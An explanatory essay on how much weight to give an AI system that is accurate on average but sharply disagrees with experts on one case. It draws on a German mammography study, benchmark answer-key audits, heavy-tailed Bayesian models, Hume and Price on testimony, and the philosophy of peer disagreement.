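# When to trust an AI system that is accurate on average but sharply dissents on one case

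## What does a good average record tell us about one sharp disagreement?

Many organisations now run an AI system alongside human experts on the same cases. The two usually agree, but occasionally the system gives an answer far from the one the experts share, and somebody has to decide what to do. That person usually knows that the system has been right very often. How much that record should count in such a case is an instance of an old statistical question about how to combine conflicting sources. Philosophers, forecasters and doctors have each worked on parts of it.

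Between August 2023 and February 2024, six sites in the German breast screening programme used Transpara, a commercial cancer-detection program, as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reported the results for 15,356 women. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the software's output. Neither radiologist thought one 69-year-old woman's mammogram was suspicious enough to refer, but Transpara marked an area in her left breast and gave the examination 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, a score that about 8% of the mammograms received. The score sent her case to a consensus conference of two readers and a programme director, who could see what the software had marked. Further imaging and a tissue examination showed that she had an invasive cancer.

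The software flagged 861 mammograms that both radiologists had passed, and the study found cancer in ten of those women.

The *overseer* is the person or body that must decide what to do with the system's output, in this case the conference. The *expert consensus* is the answer on which the relevant experts largely agree, which may still be wrong. Here the consensus was small, consisting of two radiologists who both passed the mammogram. A *sharp dissent* is a confident output of the system that lies far from the expert consensus, on a case where such a gap is rare. The German case is borderline because the marked area scored 64 out of 100, where 60 is enough to give the examination a 10, and because the software disagreed with both radiologists on more than 5% of all mammograms.

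*Average accuracy* is the share of all cases that the system gets right, or its mean score over all cases. *Accuracy on dissents* is the share of its sharp dissents in which it turns out to be right. People tend to know a system's average accuracy, but they need its accuracy on dissents to judge a sharp disagreement. The *base rate* is how common the outcome is among all comparable cases. Of the 15,356 women, 115 had breast cancer, a base rate of 0.75%. Base rates are one reason to be suspicious of average accuracy, since a reader who called every mammogram clear without looking would have been right 99.25% of the time. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen.

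### Counting the disagreements

Suppose an AI and a panel of experts have answered the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answers are now known. The numbers are invented, but they are enough for the whole argument.

| | Experts right | Experts wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 880 | 70 | 950 |
| AI wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The AI is right on 95% of the 1,000 cases and the experts on 90%. Because each case is a yes-or-no question, the AI and the experts gave the same answer on the 30 cases they both got wrong. They disagreed on 90 cases, and the AI was right in 70 of those, or 78%.

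The AI is right in 78% of its disagreements with the experts, well below its overall accuracy of 95%. Most of its correct answers came in the 880 cases that the experts also got right, and none of those cases are disagreements. Someone who reasons that "it's right 95% of the time, so it's probably right here" overstates the AI's reliability in a disagreement, even when the conclusion is correct. The experts' accuracy drops much further, from 90% overall to 22% when the AI disagrees with them.

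The 78% doesn't depend on knowing all four cells. Call the AI's accuracy *a*, the experts' accuracy *b* and the rate of disagreement *d*, all as shares of the total. Let *x* be the share of cases in which only the AI is right, and *y* the share in which only the experts are. Cases that both get right add equally to *a* and *b*, so they cancel from the difference:

*a* − *b* = *x* − *y*

On yes-or-no questions every disagreement has exactly one party in the right, so

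*d* = *x* + *y*

Add the two lines and halve the result to get *x* = (*d* + *a* − *b*)/2. Divide by *d*, and the AI's share of right answers among the disagreements is

*x*/*d* = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/(2*d*)

With the numbers above, that is 1/2 + 0.05/0.18, or 78% again. People who compare classifiers know this cancellation well. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) starts from it, since it means an auditor can find out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate on a batch of cases by looking up the truth only where they disagree.

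If the AI is more accurate than the experts on yes-or-no questions, *a* − *b* is positive and the AI must be right in more than half of the disagreements taken together. How much more than half depends on the size of the accuracy gap relative to the rate of disagreement. An AI that scored 91% against the experts' 90%, with the same 90 disagreements, would be right in only 56% of them.

For given accuracies, the more errors the AI shares with the experts, the more often it is right when they disagree. If the AI is 95% accurate, the experts are 90% accurate, and they never err on the same case, they disagree on 15% of cases and the AI is right in two-thirds of those. If the experts also err on every case the AI gets wrong, they disagree on just 5% of cases and the AI is right every time. So an overseer who knows only the two accuracies can tell that the AI is right in between 67% and 100% of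 the disagreements. The table falls between these extremes, with 30 shared errors where unrelated mistakes would produce about five.

It is also a statement about a pool, and the pool mixes cases that an overseer would want to keep apart. "The AI says yes and the experts say no" is one kind of disagreement and the reverse is another, and a low base rate can drive them to opposite extremes. In the German study the software was right about 1% of the time when it alone flagged a mammogram, and about 99% of the time when it passed one that a radiologist had flagged. A single percentage for "disagreements with radiologists" would describe neither. (A 1% yield may still justify a second look, since the conference was deciding whom to examine further and was not making a diagnosis.)

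Accuracy may also be the wrong measure. When positives are rare and matter most, evaluators often prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of actual positives that a classifier finds with the share of its positive calls that are correct. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give an example in which the F1 ranking of two classifiers depends on the items where they agree. The classifiers disagree on three items out of ten. The first calls all three positive, the second calls all three negative, and only one is positive, so the second is more accurate regardless of the results on the other seven. Suppose four of the ten items are positive in all. If both classifiers missed the other three positives, the first has the higher F1 score, because the second found no positives and scores 0. If both caught those three, the second is ahead, with 0.86 against 0.8.

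Questions with more than two possible answers weaken the result further, because both parties can be wrong in different ways. If *w* is the share of cases where that happens, the AI's share of right answers among disagreements becomes 1/2 + (*a* − *b* − *w*)/(2*d*), where *d* now includes those cases. If the 1,000 questions had four options each, and wrong answers fell at random among the three wrong options, about ten of the 30 cases that both got wrong would still be agreements and 20 would become disagreements. The AI would then be right in 70 of 110 disagreements, or 64%, the experts in 18%, and nobody in the remaining 18%. The AI is still right far more often than the experts, but "the experts are wrong" no longer implies "the AI is right". Once *w* is larger than the gap in accuracy, the AI is wrong in most disagreements, though it is still more likely to be right than the experts.

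### The ten sharpest cases

None of this is much evidence about the cases that worry overseers most. Suppose ten of the 90 disagreements in the yes-or-no table were sharp dissents, in which the AI was very confident, nearly all the experts took the opposite view, and a gap that wide was rare. Suppose also that the AI was right in three of those ten.

The table would stay the same, with totals of 70 and 20, because the AI would have been right in 67 of the other 80 disagreements (84%). It would still score 95% overall and be right in 78% of all disagreements, despite being wrong in seven of the ten sharpest. The table would also be the same if the AI had been right in all ten, or in none. The identity fixes the sum over all the disagreements, but not how the AI's successes are spread across them.

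Good calibration on average also doesn't show that an AI's stated confidence is reliable when it sharply dissents. Suppose an AI gives 95% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 950 right. It looks perfectly calibrated overall, even if it was right in only three of its ten sharp dissents, because ten cases barely affect the average.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an AI is right when it sharply disagrees with experts. If an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 cases and sharply disagrees with experts on ten, an overseer who always followed it would get 950 right, while one who sided with the experts on those ten might get 954. No ordinary evaluation would detect that difference, although the ten may well be the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. There is also reason to expect the AI's reliability to differ between sharp and mild dissents. Some sharp dissents may come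 from out-of-distribution inputs, meaning cases unlike those on which the system was trained and tested, and others may come from something real that the experts have overlooked, but average accuracy can't separate the two.

Keeping a separate record of sharp dissents is the right remedy, but a small record leaves wide uncertainty. Three correct dissents out of ten is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The lower end is the true rate at which three or more successes in ten would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. An overseer with this record can't rule out that the AI is nearly always wrong when it dissents sharply, or that it is right in almost two-thirds of such cases.

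Even if the AI was right in all ten of its sharpest dissents, that record is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, which is below the 78% that held for disagreements in general. Ten correct answers therefore could not show that its sharpest dissents are more reliable than its ordinary ones. Luck can also strongly affect the results of short runs. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate that a labeller who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time, but at least 80 out of 100 practically never.

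More cases would fix this. With 30 right out of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 21% to 40%, which is enough to say that the experts are usually right in such disputes. But at ten sharp dissents per thousand cases, collecting a hundred dissents takes ten thousand cases, and if the supplier replaces the model along the way, the old dissents may not count for the new one. Real studies quickly run into this shortage of cases. Lehnen and colleagues followed more than 15,000 women, of whom twelve had triple-negative cancer, an aggressive type. The software found eight of the twelve, or 67%, with an interval from 35% to 90%.

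### When the experts' opinion is the answer key

Everything above assumes that someone eventually learns the truth. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues list correct labels among their assumptions. In many fields, that assumption is the most likely to fail, because the only labels available are experts' judgments.

If the experts' answers are used as the answer key, the experts score 100% by definition, so *b* = 1. Every disagreement then counts as an error by the AI, so *d* = 1 − *a*. By the identity, the AI's share of right answers among disagreements is 1/2 − 1/2, which is zero however good the AI is. In the table, the 70 cases where the AI alone was right now count as mistakes, the 30 shared errors count as successes, and the AI's score falls from 95% to 91%. An overseer who consulted this record would see that the AI had never been right against the experts, but would learn nothing from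 it, because this way of scoring guarantees that result.

Few evaluations are as stark as that, but partial versions are common. The German study confirmed its cancers by examining tissue, which is as good an answer key as medicine offers. Its negatives were less certain. Of the women whom only the software had flagged, the conference recalled 149 and returned the other 712 to routine screening. The study counted those 712 as negative because they had no further work-up. Some of them may have had cancers that would show up later, and Lehnen and colleagues acknowledge that their follow-up was too short to find out. Investigators in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that also used AI as an independent third reader, had the same difficulty. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, they put off judging the dismissed flags until enough time had passed for missed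 cancers to surface.

Elangovan and colleagues study what happens when the answer key is a majority vote. Their main data are 500 chest X-rays, each labelled by five radiologists, with the majority label taken as the truth. If a share *p* of experts choose the majority label, another expert from the same population should match it with probability *p*, and so score about *p* on average. On images where the five had split three to two, three further radiologists averaged 63% accuracy, close to the predicted 60% and not far from a coin toss. Where the five were unanimous, the same three averaged 95%. We therefore can't tell a specialist from a guesser by their scores on contested cases, and a weak model tested mostly on such cases will look like an expert. Elangovan and colleagues recommend sorting results by how far the experts agreed, and relying most on the cases where agreement was high.

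For catching weak models this is good advice. On unanimous images, radiologists were 98% accurate at spotting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, and Google's Gemini 3 Preview managed 72%, a gap that the contested images had mostly hidden. For judging sharp dissents it's a different story. Unanimous cases are exactly where sharp dissents occur, and there the method counts every dissent as an error before anyone has looked at it. I doubt

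 that five radiologists all missed the same pacemaker, a sensible overseer might say, and for support devices that is surely the right reaction. But the scoring would have come out the same had the model been right.

Calibration figures have the same problem. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) describes an ideal system that reproduces the spread of human judgement exactly, giving 60% to an answer that 60% of people would choose. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it is 100% accurate against a majority-vote key, but its confidence on those items is 60%. The usual calibration error is the difference between accuracy and average confidence, so the system has an error of 40 points on those items even though it describes people correctly.

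An answer key is more likely to be wrong where an AI contradicts it, and much more likely where many AIs do. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measures this on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test whose 50,000 validation images other researchers have since relabelled by hand. By the newer of two relabellings, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. The share rises to 28% among images where one older network, ResNet-50, contradicts the label, and to 61% among the 1,892 images where all 66 classifiers in Guo's main group do. But an overseer usually has only one system, and the label was correct in nearly three-quarters of ResNet-50's contradictions. Even when the label is wrong, the classifier may be wrong too.

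*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines the results of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of specialist questions that experts wrote to be hard for AI. The model had up to five attempts at each question, and the original grading rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physics PhD students reviewed those 98 and traced 86 to a defect in the question or answer key and four to a grader that had rejected a correct answer. The other eight were real mistakes by the model. On the 116 questions left after removing the defective ones, the model's average score was 79%, compared with 47% on the original set.

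One of the 86 is simple enough to check by hand. The question concerns the angles between four stars as seen by two observers in relative motion, and asks for the ratio of two quantities, each of the form 1 minus a cosine. The answer key gave −√2, while the model gave 2 − √2, about 0.59. A cosine never exceeds 1, so neither quantity can be negative, and the key's negative ratio must be wrong. The reviewer found that the question's author did the algebra correctly but made an arithmetic error in the last line.

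The 86 are not all correct dissents, because the category includes questions that were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption, where no answer could be called right. The reviewers also saw an AI-generated preliminary review, which may have influenced them. Of the 84 questions that two people reviewed, they disagreed on 24, and in 13 of those one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the model; a third review settled each dispute. The audit covered only answers marked wrong under the key, so any wrong key that the model matched is still in the data. A larger difference from the overseer's problem is that the model contradicted an answer key, which can rest on one specialist's working and is much weaker than a consensus. When Ansari and colleagues took the disputed questions to other physicists, those physicists mostly found fault with the question or the key. The audit didn't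 test whether the model would do as well against physicists who had all looked at the question and agreed.

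## Should belief move more or less as the gap widens?

An overseer may have seen too few sharp dissents to judge how reliable they are, but still knows how far apart the two answers are. A wide gap could mean that the AI has found something big or that it has broken down, so it isn't obvious whether belief should move more or less as the gap widens. Statisticians have a standard way of combining two conflicting measurements, and the result for wide gaps depends almost entirely on what they assume about very large errors.

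Suppose hydrologists agree that the water table at a site lies 40 metres down, and an AI working from a separate survey puts it at 50. Treat the two answers as noisy measurements of one quantity, with unrelated errors that follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve and have a standard deviation of 1 metre each. Measured from the experts' figure, the answers are 0 and 10. The *precision* of a measurement is 1 divided by its variance, and the best estimate is an average that weights each measurement by its precision:

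estimate = (*p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂)/(*p*₁ + *p*₂)

Both precisions are 1 here, so the estimate is 5, or 45 metres down. Its variance is 1/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) = 1/2, so its standard deviation is 0.71. The overseer should be 95% sure that the water lies between 43.6 and 46.4 metres down.

The gap affects neither the weights nor the final uncertainty. If the AI had said 41 metres, or 1,040, its estimate would still have received half the weight, and the overseer would have ended up just as confident. With a gap of 10 metres, the overseer becomes confident in a depth that both estimates all but rule out, since 45 metres is five standard deviations from each. If the assumptions were right, a gap at least this wide would occur about once in 650 billion cases, so anyone who saw one would do better to doubt the assumptions than to drill to 45 metres. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed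 models and conflict resolution*, a review of fifty years of work on this problem, likewise object that a compromise is not realistic when it conflicts with every source that went into it.

### Errors with heavy tails

The usual remedy is to replace the normal curve with a *heavy-tailed error* pattern, in which very large mistakes are much more common. The Cauchy curve, for example, looks like a bell in the middle but falls off only with the square of the distance from the center.

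With normal errors, the AI's answer of 10 is about 13,000 times more likely if the true value is 1 than if it is 0, so it moves belief very strongly towards 10. With Cauchy errors of the same scale, it is only 1.23 times more likely. If the AI had answered 100, the normal ratio would have 44 digits and the Cauchy ratio would be 1.02. A very distant answer from a heavy-tailed source hardly favours any plausible value over another, so it leaves belief roughly where it was.

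Dawid in 1973 and O'Hagan in 1979 turned this into theorems. Andrade and O’Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, give a version whose conditions are easier to check. Write *μ* for the true value, *p*(*μ*) for what the experts' judgement implies about it, and *f*(*y* − *μ*) for the probability density of the AI's answer *y* when the truth is *μ*. Suppose *f* falls off like a power of the error, and *p* falls off sufficiently faster. Then, with some conditions on the smoothness of *f*,

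*p*(*μ* | *y*) → *p*(*μ*) as *y* → ∞

As the AI's answer moves further away, the overseer's belief returns to what it was before seeing that answer. By the same theorem, if *p* has the heavier tail, belief moves instead to *f*(*y* − *μ*), the AI's answer with the AI's own margin of error. In both cases, the overseer ends up discarding the source more prone to extreme errors as the gap grows.

Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, compare three curves for the source under suspicion. With a normal curve, the source's pull on belief grows in proportion to the gap, without limit. With a Cauchy curve, the pull grows, peaks and then fades away. A double exponential curve has tails thicker than the normal's but thinner than the Cauchy's, and the pull grows and then levels off. So as the gap widens, belief can move more,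 no further or less, depending on how likely the overseer thinks extreme errors are.

An overseer who throws out a wild answer about the water table should still conclude that the system is more erratic than they had thought. Andrade and O'Hagan use a heavy-tailed model to estimate the spread of five numbers: 1, 2, 2, 4 and a fifth that they make larger and larger. Without the fifth number, the estimated spread is 2.69. With it, the estimate rises, then settles at 4.76 however extreme the number becomes.

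### A system that malfunctions 2% of the time

The theorem covers gaps that grow without limit, but overseers deal with finite ones. A simple model shows the gap at which belief should start to move less. Given the experts' judgement, let the truth follow a normal curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In 98% of cases the AI works properly and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the other 2% it malfunctions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Nothing in the output shows which has happened.

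If the AI is working, the variance of the gap is 1 + 1 = 2, and the density at a gap of 4 is 0.0052. If it is malfunctioning, the variance is 1 + 100 = 101 and the density is 0.0367, about seven times as high. Weighting these densities by the prior chances of 98% and 2% gives 0.00506 and 0.00073, so the chance of a malfunction is 0.00073/0.00579, or about 13%. A working AI should get half the weight, which would put the estimate at 2. A malfunctioning one should get about 1%, which would put it at 0.04. The best estimate is the average of the two weighted by their chances, 0.87 × 2 + 0.13 × 0.04 = 1.75.

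| Gap | Chance of malfunction | Best estimate | Estimate if the AI never malfunctioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 13% | 1.75 | 2 |
| 6 | 95% | 0.20 | 3 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0.10 | 5 |

Up to a gap of about 4 metres, a bigger disagreement moves the overseer further towards the AI. Beyond that, the AI's influence falls sharply. An answer 6 metres from the experts' moves the overseer less than an answer 2 metres away, because a malfunction is about 950 times as likely as normal operation to produce it. The malfunction rate hardly matters in everyday use, when the AI agrees with the experts to within a metre or two, but at a gap of 6 metres it almost entirely determines how far the overseer moves.

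(Strictly, the AI in this model never loses all its influence. Its malfunctions are themselves normal, so a very distant answer still gets 1% of the say, and at a gap of 100 the estimate creeps back up to 0.99. The theorem needs a tail that stays heavy all the way out.)

### When the experts share a blind spot

The example can also be reversed, so that the AI always works properly but the experts share a blind spot in 2% of cases, perhaps because they all learned the same rule of thumb and it fails on one type of rock. In those cases, the truth is spread around their figure with a standard deviation of 10. The arithmetic is the mirror image of the table. The best estimate is 1.01 at a gap of 2, 2.25 at 4, and 5.80 at 6, which is almost the AI's answer, so a wide gap is strong evidence for the AI.

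Usually both the experts and the AI can fail. Suppose the experts have a blind spot in 1% of cases and the AI malfunctions in 2%, independently. At a gap of 6, there is a 64% chance that only the AI has failed, a 32% chance that only the experts have, and about a 3% chance that both are sound and the gap is due to chance. The average estimate is 2.04, but the truth is probably close to either 0, the experts' estimate, or 6, the AI's. An overseer who acted on the average would be preparing for a case that rarely occurs.

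Widening the gap to 10 barely changes the odds, which stay at about two to one against the AI. A wide gap shows that at least one side has failed badly. If the two sides' errors are spread equally widely when they fail, the gap doesn't help identify which side failed, and the odds are the ratio of the two failure rates.

The number of experts can shift those odds. Andrade and O'Hagan show that tails combine when several sources agree. The joint curve for five independent experts falls off much faster than the curve for any one of them, so the group outweighs a lone dissenter with the same kind of tail. This result depends on the experts being independent. Experts with correlated errors tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so five of them may provide little more evidence than one.

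### Hume, Price and improbable reports

So far, a very surprising answer from a source that sometimes fails has been a reason to suspect the source. The philosopher David Hume argued something similar about human witnesses in his 1748 essay on miracles. He held that testimony loses force as the event it reports becomes more unusual, and that we should weigh how unlikely the event is against how unlikely it is that the witness is wrong.

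Richard Price, who published Bayes's theorem after Bayes's death, rejected Hume's rule that we should disbelieve a report when the event is less likely than an error by the source. Earman reprints his reply in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Suppose a newspaper is right two times in three, and it prints nine uncommon facts, such as a person living into their hundredth year or a woman giving birth to triplets. Each is less likely than an error by the newspaper, so a reader following Hume would reject all nine, even though by assumption six are true. Lotteries are a more extreme example, because the odds against any particular draw are enormous, yet we readily believe an ordinary report of the result.

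Price's newspaper is right two times in three when it reports uncommon facts, so that figure already measures its accuracy on dissents. An overseer who knew the same figure for an AI wouldn't need to discount its claim further for being improbable. Most overseers know only an AI's average accuracy, so the improbability does matter, but how much depends on how the AI goes wrong.

Earman sets out the arithmetic, which goes back to the mathematician Laplace. A witness who is wrong one time in ten reports that ticket 79 has won a lottery with 1,000 tickets. The chance that 79 won and she reported it correctly is 1/1,000 × 0.9, or 0.0009. The chance that another ticket won and she wrongly reported 79 is 999/1,000 × 0.1 × 1/999, or 0.0001. The 1/999 assumes that when she is wrong, she is equally likely to name any of the 999 losing tickets. The report is therefore 90% likely to be true, and it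 would be just as credible with a million tickets.

Next, the same witness reports that a white ball was drawn from a set of 999 black balls and one white one. The chance of a true report is again 0.0009. But every mistake about a black ball now produces the answer "white", so the chance of a false report is 999/1,000 × 0.1, or 0.0999. The probability that the ball was white is 1 in 112. The event is as improbable and the witness as reliable as in the lottery, yet the report is less than 1% likely to be true, down from 90%. The lottery report would be just as unlikely to be true if the witness had bet on 79 and named it whenever she misreported.

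Price himself missed this. He claimed that a witness who is wrong one time in ten makes the drawing of one black ball from among 99 white ones nine-to-one likely. The correct figure is 1 in 12. But Hume's principle fails as a general rule too, because it doesn't hold for the lottery. (Earman's harsh reading of Hume has its opponents, among them Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, and Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*. The arithmetic is the same whoever has understood Hume correctly.)

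How far belief should move depends on how likely an error was to produce this particular answer. An AI that answers "cancer" to a yes-or-no question is like the witness with the balls, because every false alarm gives the same answer. That is why so few of the German software's lone flags turned out to be cancers. An AI that picks one answer out of thousands is closer to the lottery witness, provided its mistakes are spread across many different answers.

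If the experts put the water table at 40 metres and the AI says 131, the most likely explanation is that the AI answered in feet, since 40 metres is about 131 feet. No general model of malfunctions would single out that number, but anyone who noticed the conversion would stop treating the answer as a dissent. A wider spread of malfunctions can also make a dissent more credible. If malfunctions in the worked example had a standard deviation of 100, ten times larger than before, the chance of a malfunction at a gap of 6 would fall from 95% to 70%, and the best estimate would rise from 0.20 to 0.90. Malfunctions with that much spread would seldom produce an answer as close as 6, so an answer of 6 is a little more likely to have come from a working system.

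### The largest of many gaps

A sharp dissent usually reaches an overseer because somebody has looked through many cases and picked out the ones where the AI and the experts disagree most. Choosing cases this way also selects for large errors.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyse this for people choosing between options. Even if each estimate of an option's value is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated. If three options are all worth exactly 0 and each is estimated with normal noise of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options it averages about 2, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

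Picking out the cases with the largest gaps also selects for large errors. If the hydrologists are exactly right at 1,000 sites and the AI's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the site where the AI most exceeds the hydrologists will show a gap of about 3.2 metres on average, all of it AI error. An overseer who takes the AI at face value on its most striking cases will be disappointed even if the AI is unbiased and never malfunctions.

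Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with what was known beforehand and so pulls extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. The worked example already does this, since it starts with the experts' judgement and then adjusts. If its assumptions are right, the best estimate at a gap of 4 is 1.75, whether that case was the only one or the widest of a thousand. An overseer who has made this adjustment properly shouldn't discount the estimate again because someone selected the case for its wide gap.

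### Clemente's batting average

Pulling extreme results back towards the average works well overall, but it can go badly wrong on the one case that really is exceptional. In the standard example, from baseball, 18 players had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. The group's batting average, the share of tries that succeeded, was 0.265. Roberto Clemente led with 0.400.

Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, describes an attempt to predict how each player would do over the rest of the season. The James–Stein method, a well-known way of shrinking estimates, moves every player's average towards the group's by the same proportion:

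prediction = *M* + *B*(*x* − *M*)

Here *x* is the player's own average, *M* is the group's, and *B* is the share of the gap to keep. This is again a precision-weighted average, with the group as the consensus and the player's own record as the dissenting source. For these players *B* is about a fifth. Using each player's early average as his prediction would have more than tripled the total squared error.

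The method predicted that Clemente would hit 0.294, but he hit 0.346. A low total error can hide poor performance on genuinely unusual cases, which Efron calls the Clemente problem. Pericchi and Perez rework the same data. The table compares their version of the standard prediction, which differs slightly from Efron's, with one that assumes the players' true abilities follow a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, which allows for the occasional exceptional player.

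| Player | First 45 tries | Standard prediction | Heavy-tailed prediction | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.314 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.301 | 0.298 |
| Howard | 0.356 | 0.282 | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| Johnstone | 0.333 | 0.277 | 0.282 | 0.222 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.316 |

The other three fast starters fell back a long way, Johnstone to well below the group's average. Thurman Munson, who had started second from last, beat every player in the table except Clemente. Nobody could have told from the early figures alone that Clemente's gap was mostly real and Munson's was entirely noise. Clemente's 0.400 was only about two standard deviations above the group, which is hardly a sharp dissent. Baseball fans knew that the group was a poor guide to Clemente, but they knew it from his earlier seasons, not from the size of the gap.

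The heavy-tailed prediction does better for him, and Pericchi and Perez report that it also lowers the average squared error over all 18 players by 5%. All of that gain comes from Clemente. For the other 17 players, the squared errors in Pericchi and Perez's table total about 6% more than under the standard method. The predictions for Munson and Johnstone are both worse because the heavy-tailed method gives more weight to their misleading starts. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, notes that this kind of protection always involves a trade-off, because a heavy-tailed method estimates less efficiently than a normal one when a data set contains no outliers.

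Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake about the exception would do. In *Rejoinder*, his reply to commentators, Efron (2010) remarks that dragging down "the Clemente of drugs" might seem less desirable than dragging down a batter.

### What routine cases leave open

This approach depends on the thickness of the tails, which is what an overseer is least able to measure. Large errors are rare by definition, so ordinary cases contain little information about them. Pericchi and Perez compared models of the baseball data using two standard scores. The scores barely differed between the light-tailed and heavy-tailed models, and were slightly better for the light-tailed ones, even though those had predicted Clemente worst.

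Even a large sample may not show how thick a tail is. *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* (2011) reports how often eight statistical tests detect that a tail falls off like a power law rather than exponentially. When the tail was much heavier than exponential, every test detected it at least 99% of the time with 200 observations. When it was only mildly heavier, the best test detected it just 24% of the time, even with 500 observations. Estimates of thickness can also err in either direction. *How We Tend To Overestimate Powerlaw Tail Exponents* (2012) argues from simulations that samples usually make tails look thinner than they are. *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns*, which uses financial data, shows that a thinner tail can also be mistaken for a power law, even with 50,000 observations above the threshold.

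In the worked example, suppose the overseer has followed the AI through 1,000 cases without seeing a malfunction. This is good evidence against a malfunction rate of 2%, but it can't rule out a rate of 0.2% or 0.02%. A clean record would occur about 14% of the time at the first of those rates and 82% of the time at the second. Now the AI gives an answer 6 metres from the experts' figure. If the rate is 0.2%, there is a 66% chance that the AI has malfunctioned, and the best estimate is 1.07. If the rate is 0.02%, the chance is 16% and the best estimate is 2.53, most of the way to the even split that would be right for a faultless AI.

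## Is the system a peer, an authority or an instrument?

How far experts should move towards a system's sharp dissent depends on how often each side fails badly, and routine cases provide little evidence of that. Experts who are sure of their answer may still infer from it that the system has failed this time. Philosophers have debated for about twenty years whether this inference is justified, mostly using examples about splitting a restaurant bill.

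*Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives the best-known example of a disagreement between *epistemic peers*, people who are equally well informed and equally good at judging a particular sort of question. Five friends agree to add a 20% tip and split the total equally. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they have disagreed, each has been right as often as the other. Neither is tired or has had more wine. Christensen thinks the diner who got $43 should now regard the two answers as about equally likely.

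On *conciliatory* views, someone who disagrees with a peer should move substantially towards the peer's answer, while on *steadfast* views it is often reasonable to stay put. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* traces the split to a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, people should not rely on their own reasoning about the disputed question when deciding how much weight another person's belief deserves. Without some such rule, the diner could argue that because the answer is $43 and his friend said $45, she is wrong and can be ignored. A novice could dismiss a whole field of experts in the same way.

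Experts who decide that a system has malfunctioned purely because its answer differs from theirs are making the diner's argument. They can still look at the case again, because Independence restricts only how they rate the dissenter.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) describes two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them is 70% confident at each disagreement that he was right, then after 100 disagreements he will think he was right in about 70 of them, and he will be very confident that he is the better judge. Yet all he has learned is that his friend's verdicts differ from his. An AI's record is worthless for the same reason if it was scored against the experts' own answers.

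Thomas Kelly objects that the conciliatory view throws away evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% probability. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while a peer misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and the correct reading seems to get no more weight than the mistaken one. Kelly thinks the person who read the evidence correctly should stay closer to 20%. He may be right, but this is hard to use as advice, because the person who misread the evidence also believes they read it correctly.

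Christensen's reply includes a third party who sees the evidence and both opinions. If she can assess the evidence herself, she should end up below 50%, because her own assessment counts too. An overseer with the relevant skills is in that position, but one without them can judge only by the two sides' credentials.

### A share larger than the bill

Christensen then changes the friend's answer to $450, which is more than the whole bill. Almost nobody thinks the diner should now move toward her answer, though he seems to be dismissing her because of the very answer they disagree about. Christensen's explanation is that the diner has also checked that a share can't exceed the total, and that this check is far more reliable than mental arithmetic. The friend has evidently not made this check. The diner would have rejected $450 if he had calculated it himself.

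High confidence doesn't have the same effect. Suppose a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and finding out whether it won means adding three six-digit numbers. The diner adds them, finds no match and is more than 99.9999% sure that the ticket lost. His friend adds them and announces that she has won. Unless she is joking, he should become much less sure, because each answer rests on a single mental calculation. It doesn't help if the answer feels obvious. Christensen imagines two people who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime, and who are both very rarely wrong. If they disagree about a number, neither has grounds to prefer his own answer.

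Fakhri (2021), in *How to Stand Your Ground in the Face of Moral Disagreement*, explains the extreme cases differently. On his account, the diner compares his reasons for regarding his friend as a peer with his reasons for thinking she has made a mistake. If he got $46 and she got $44, these reasons are about equally strong and he should revise his belief. If she got $460, the reasons to think she made a mistake are much stronger. This fits the examples, but it lets the diner use his own calculation to judge whether his friend is reliable, which Independence was meant to prevent.

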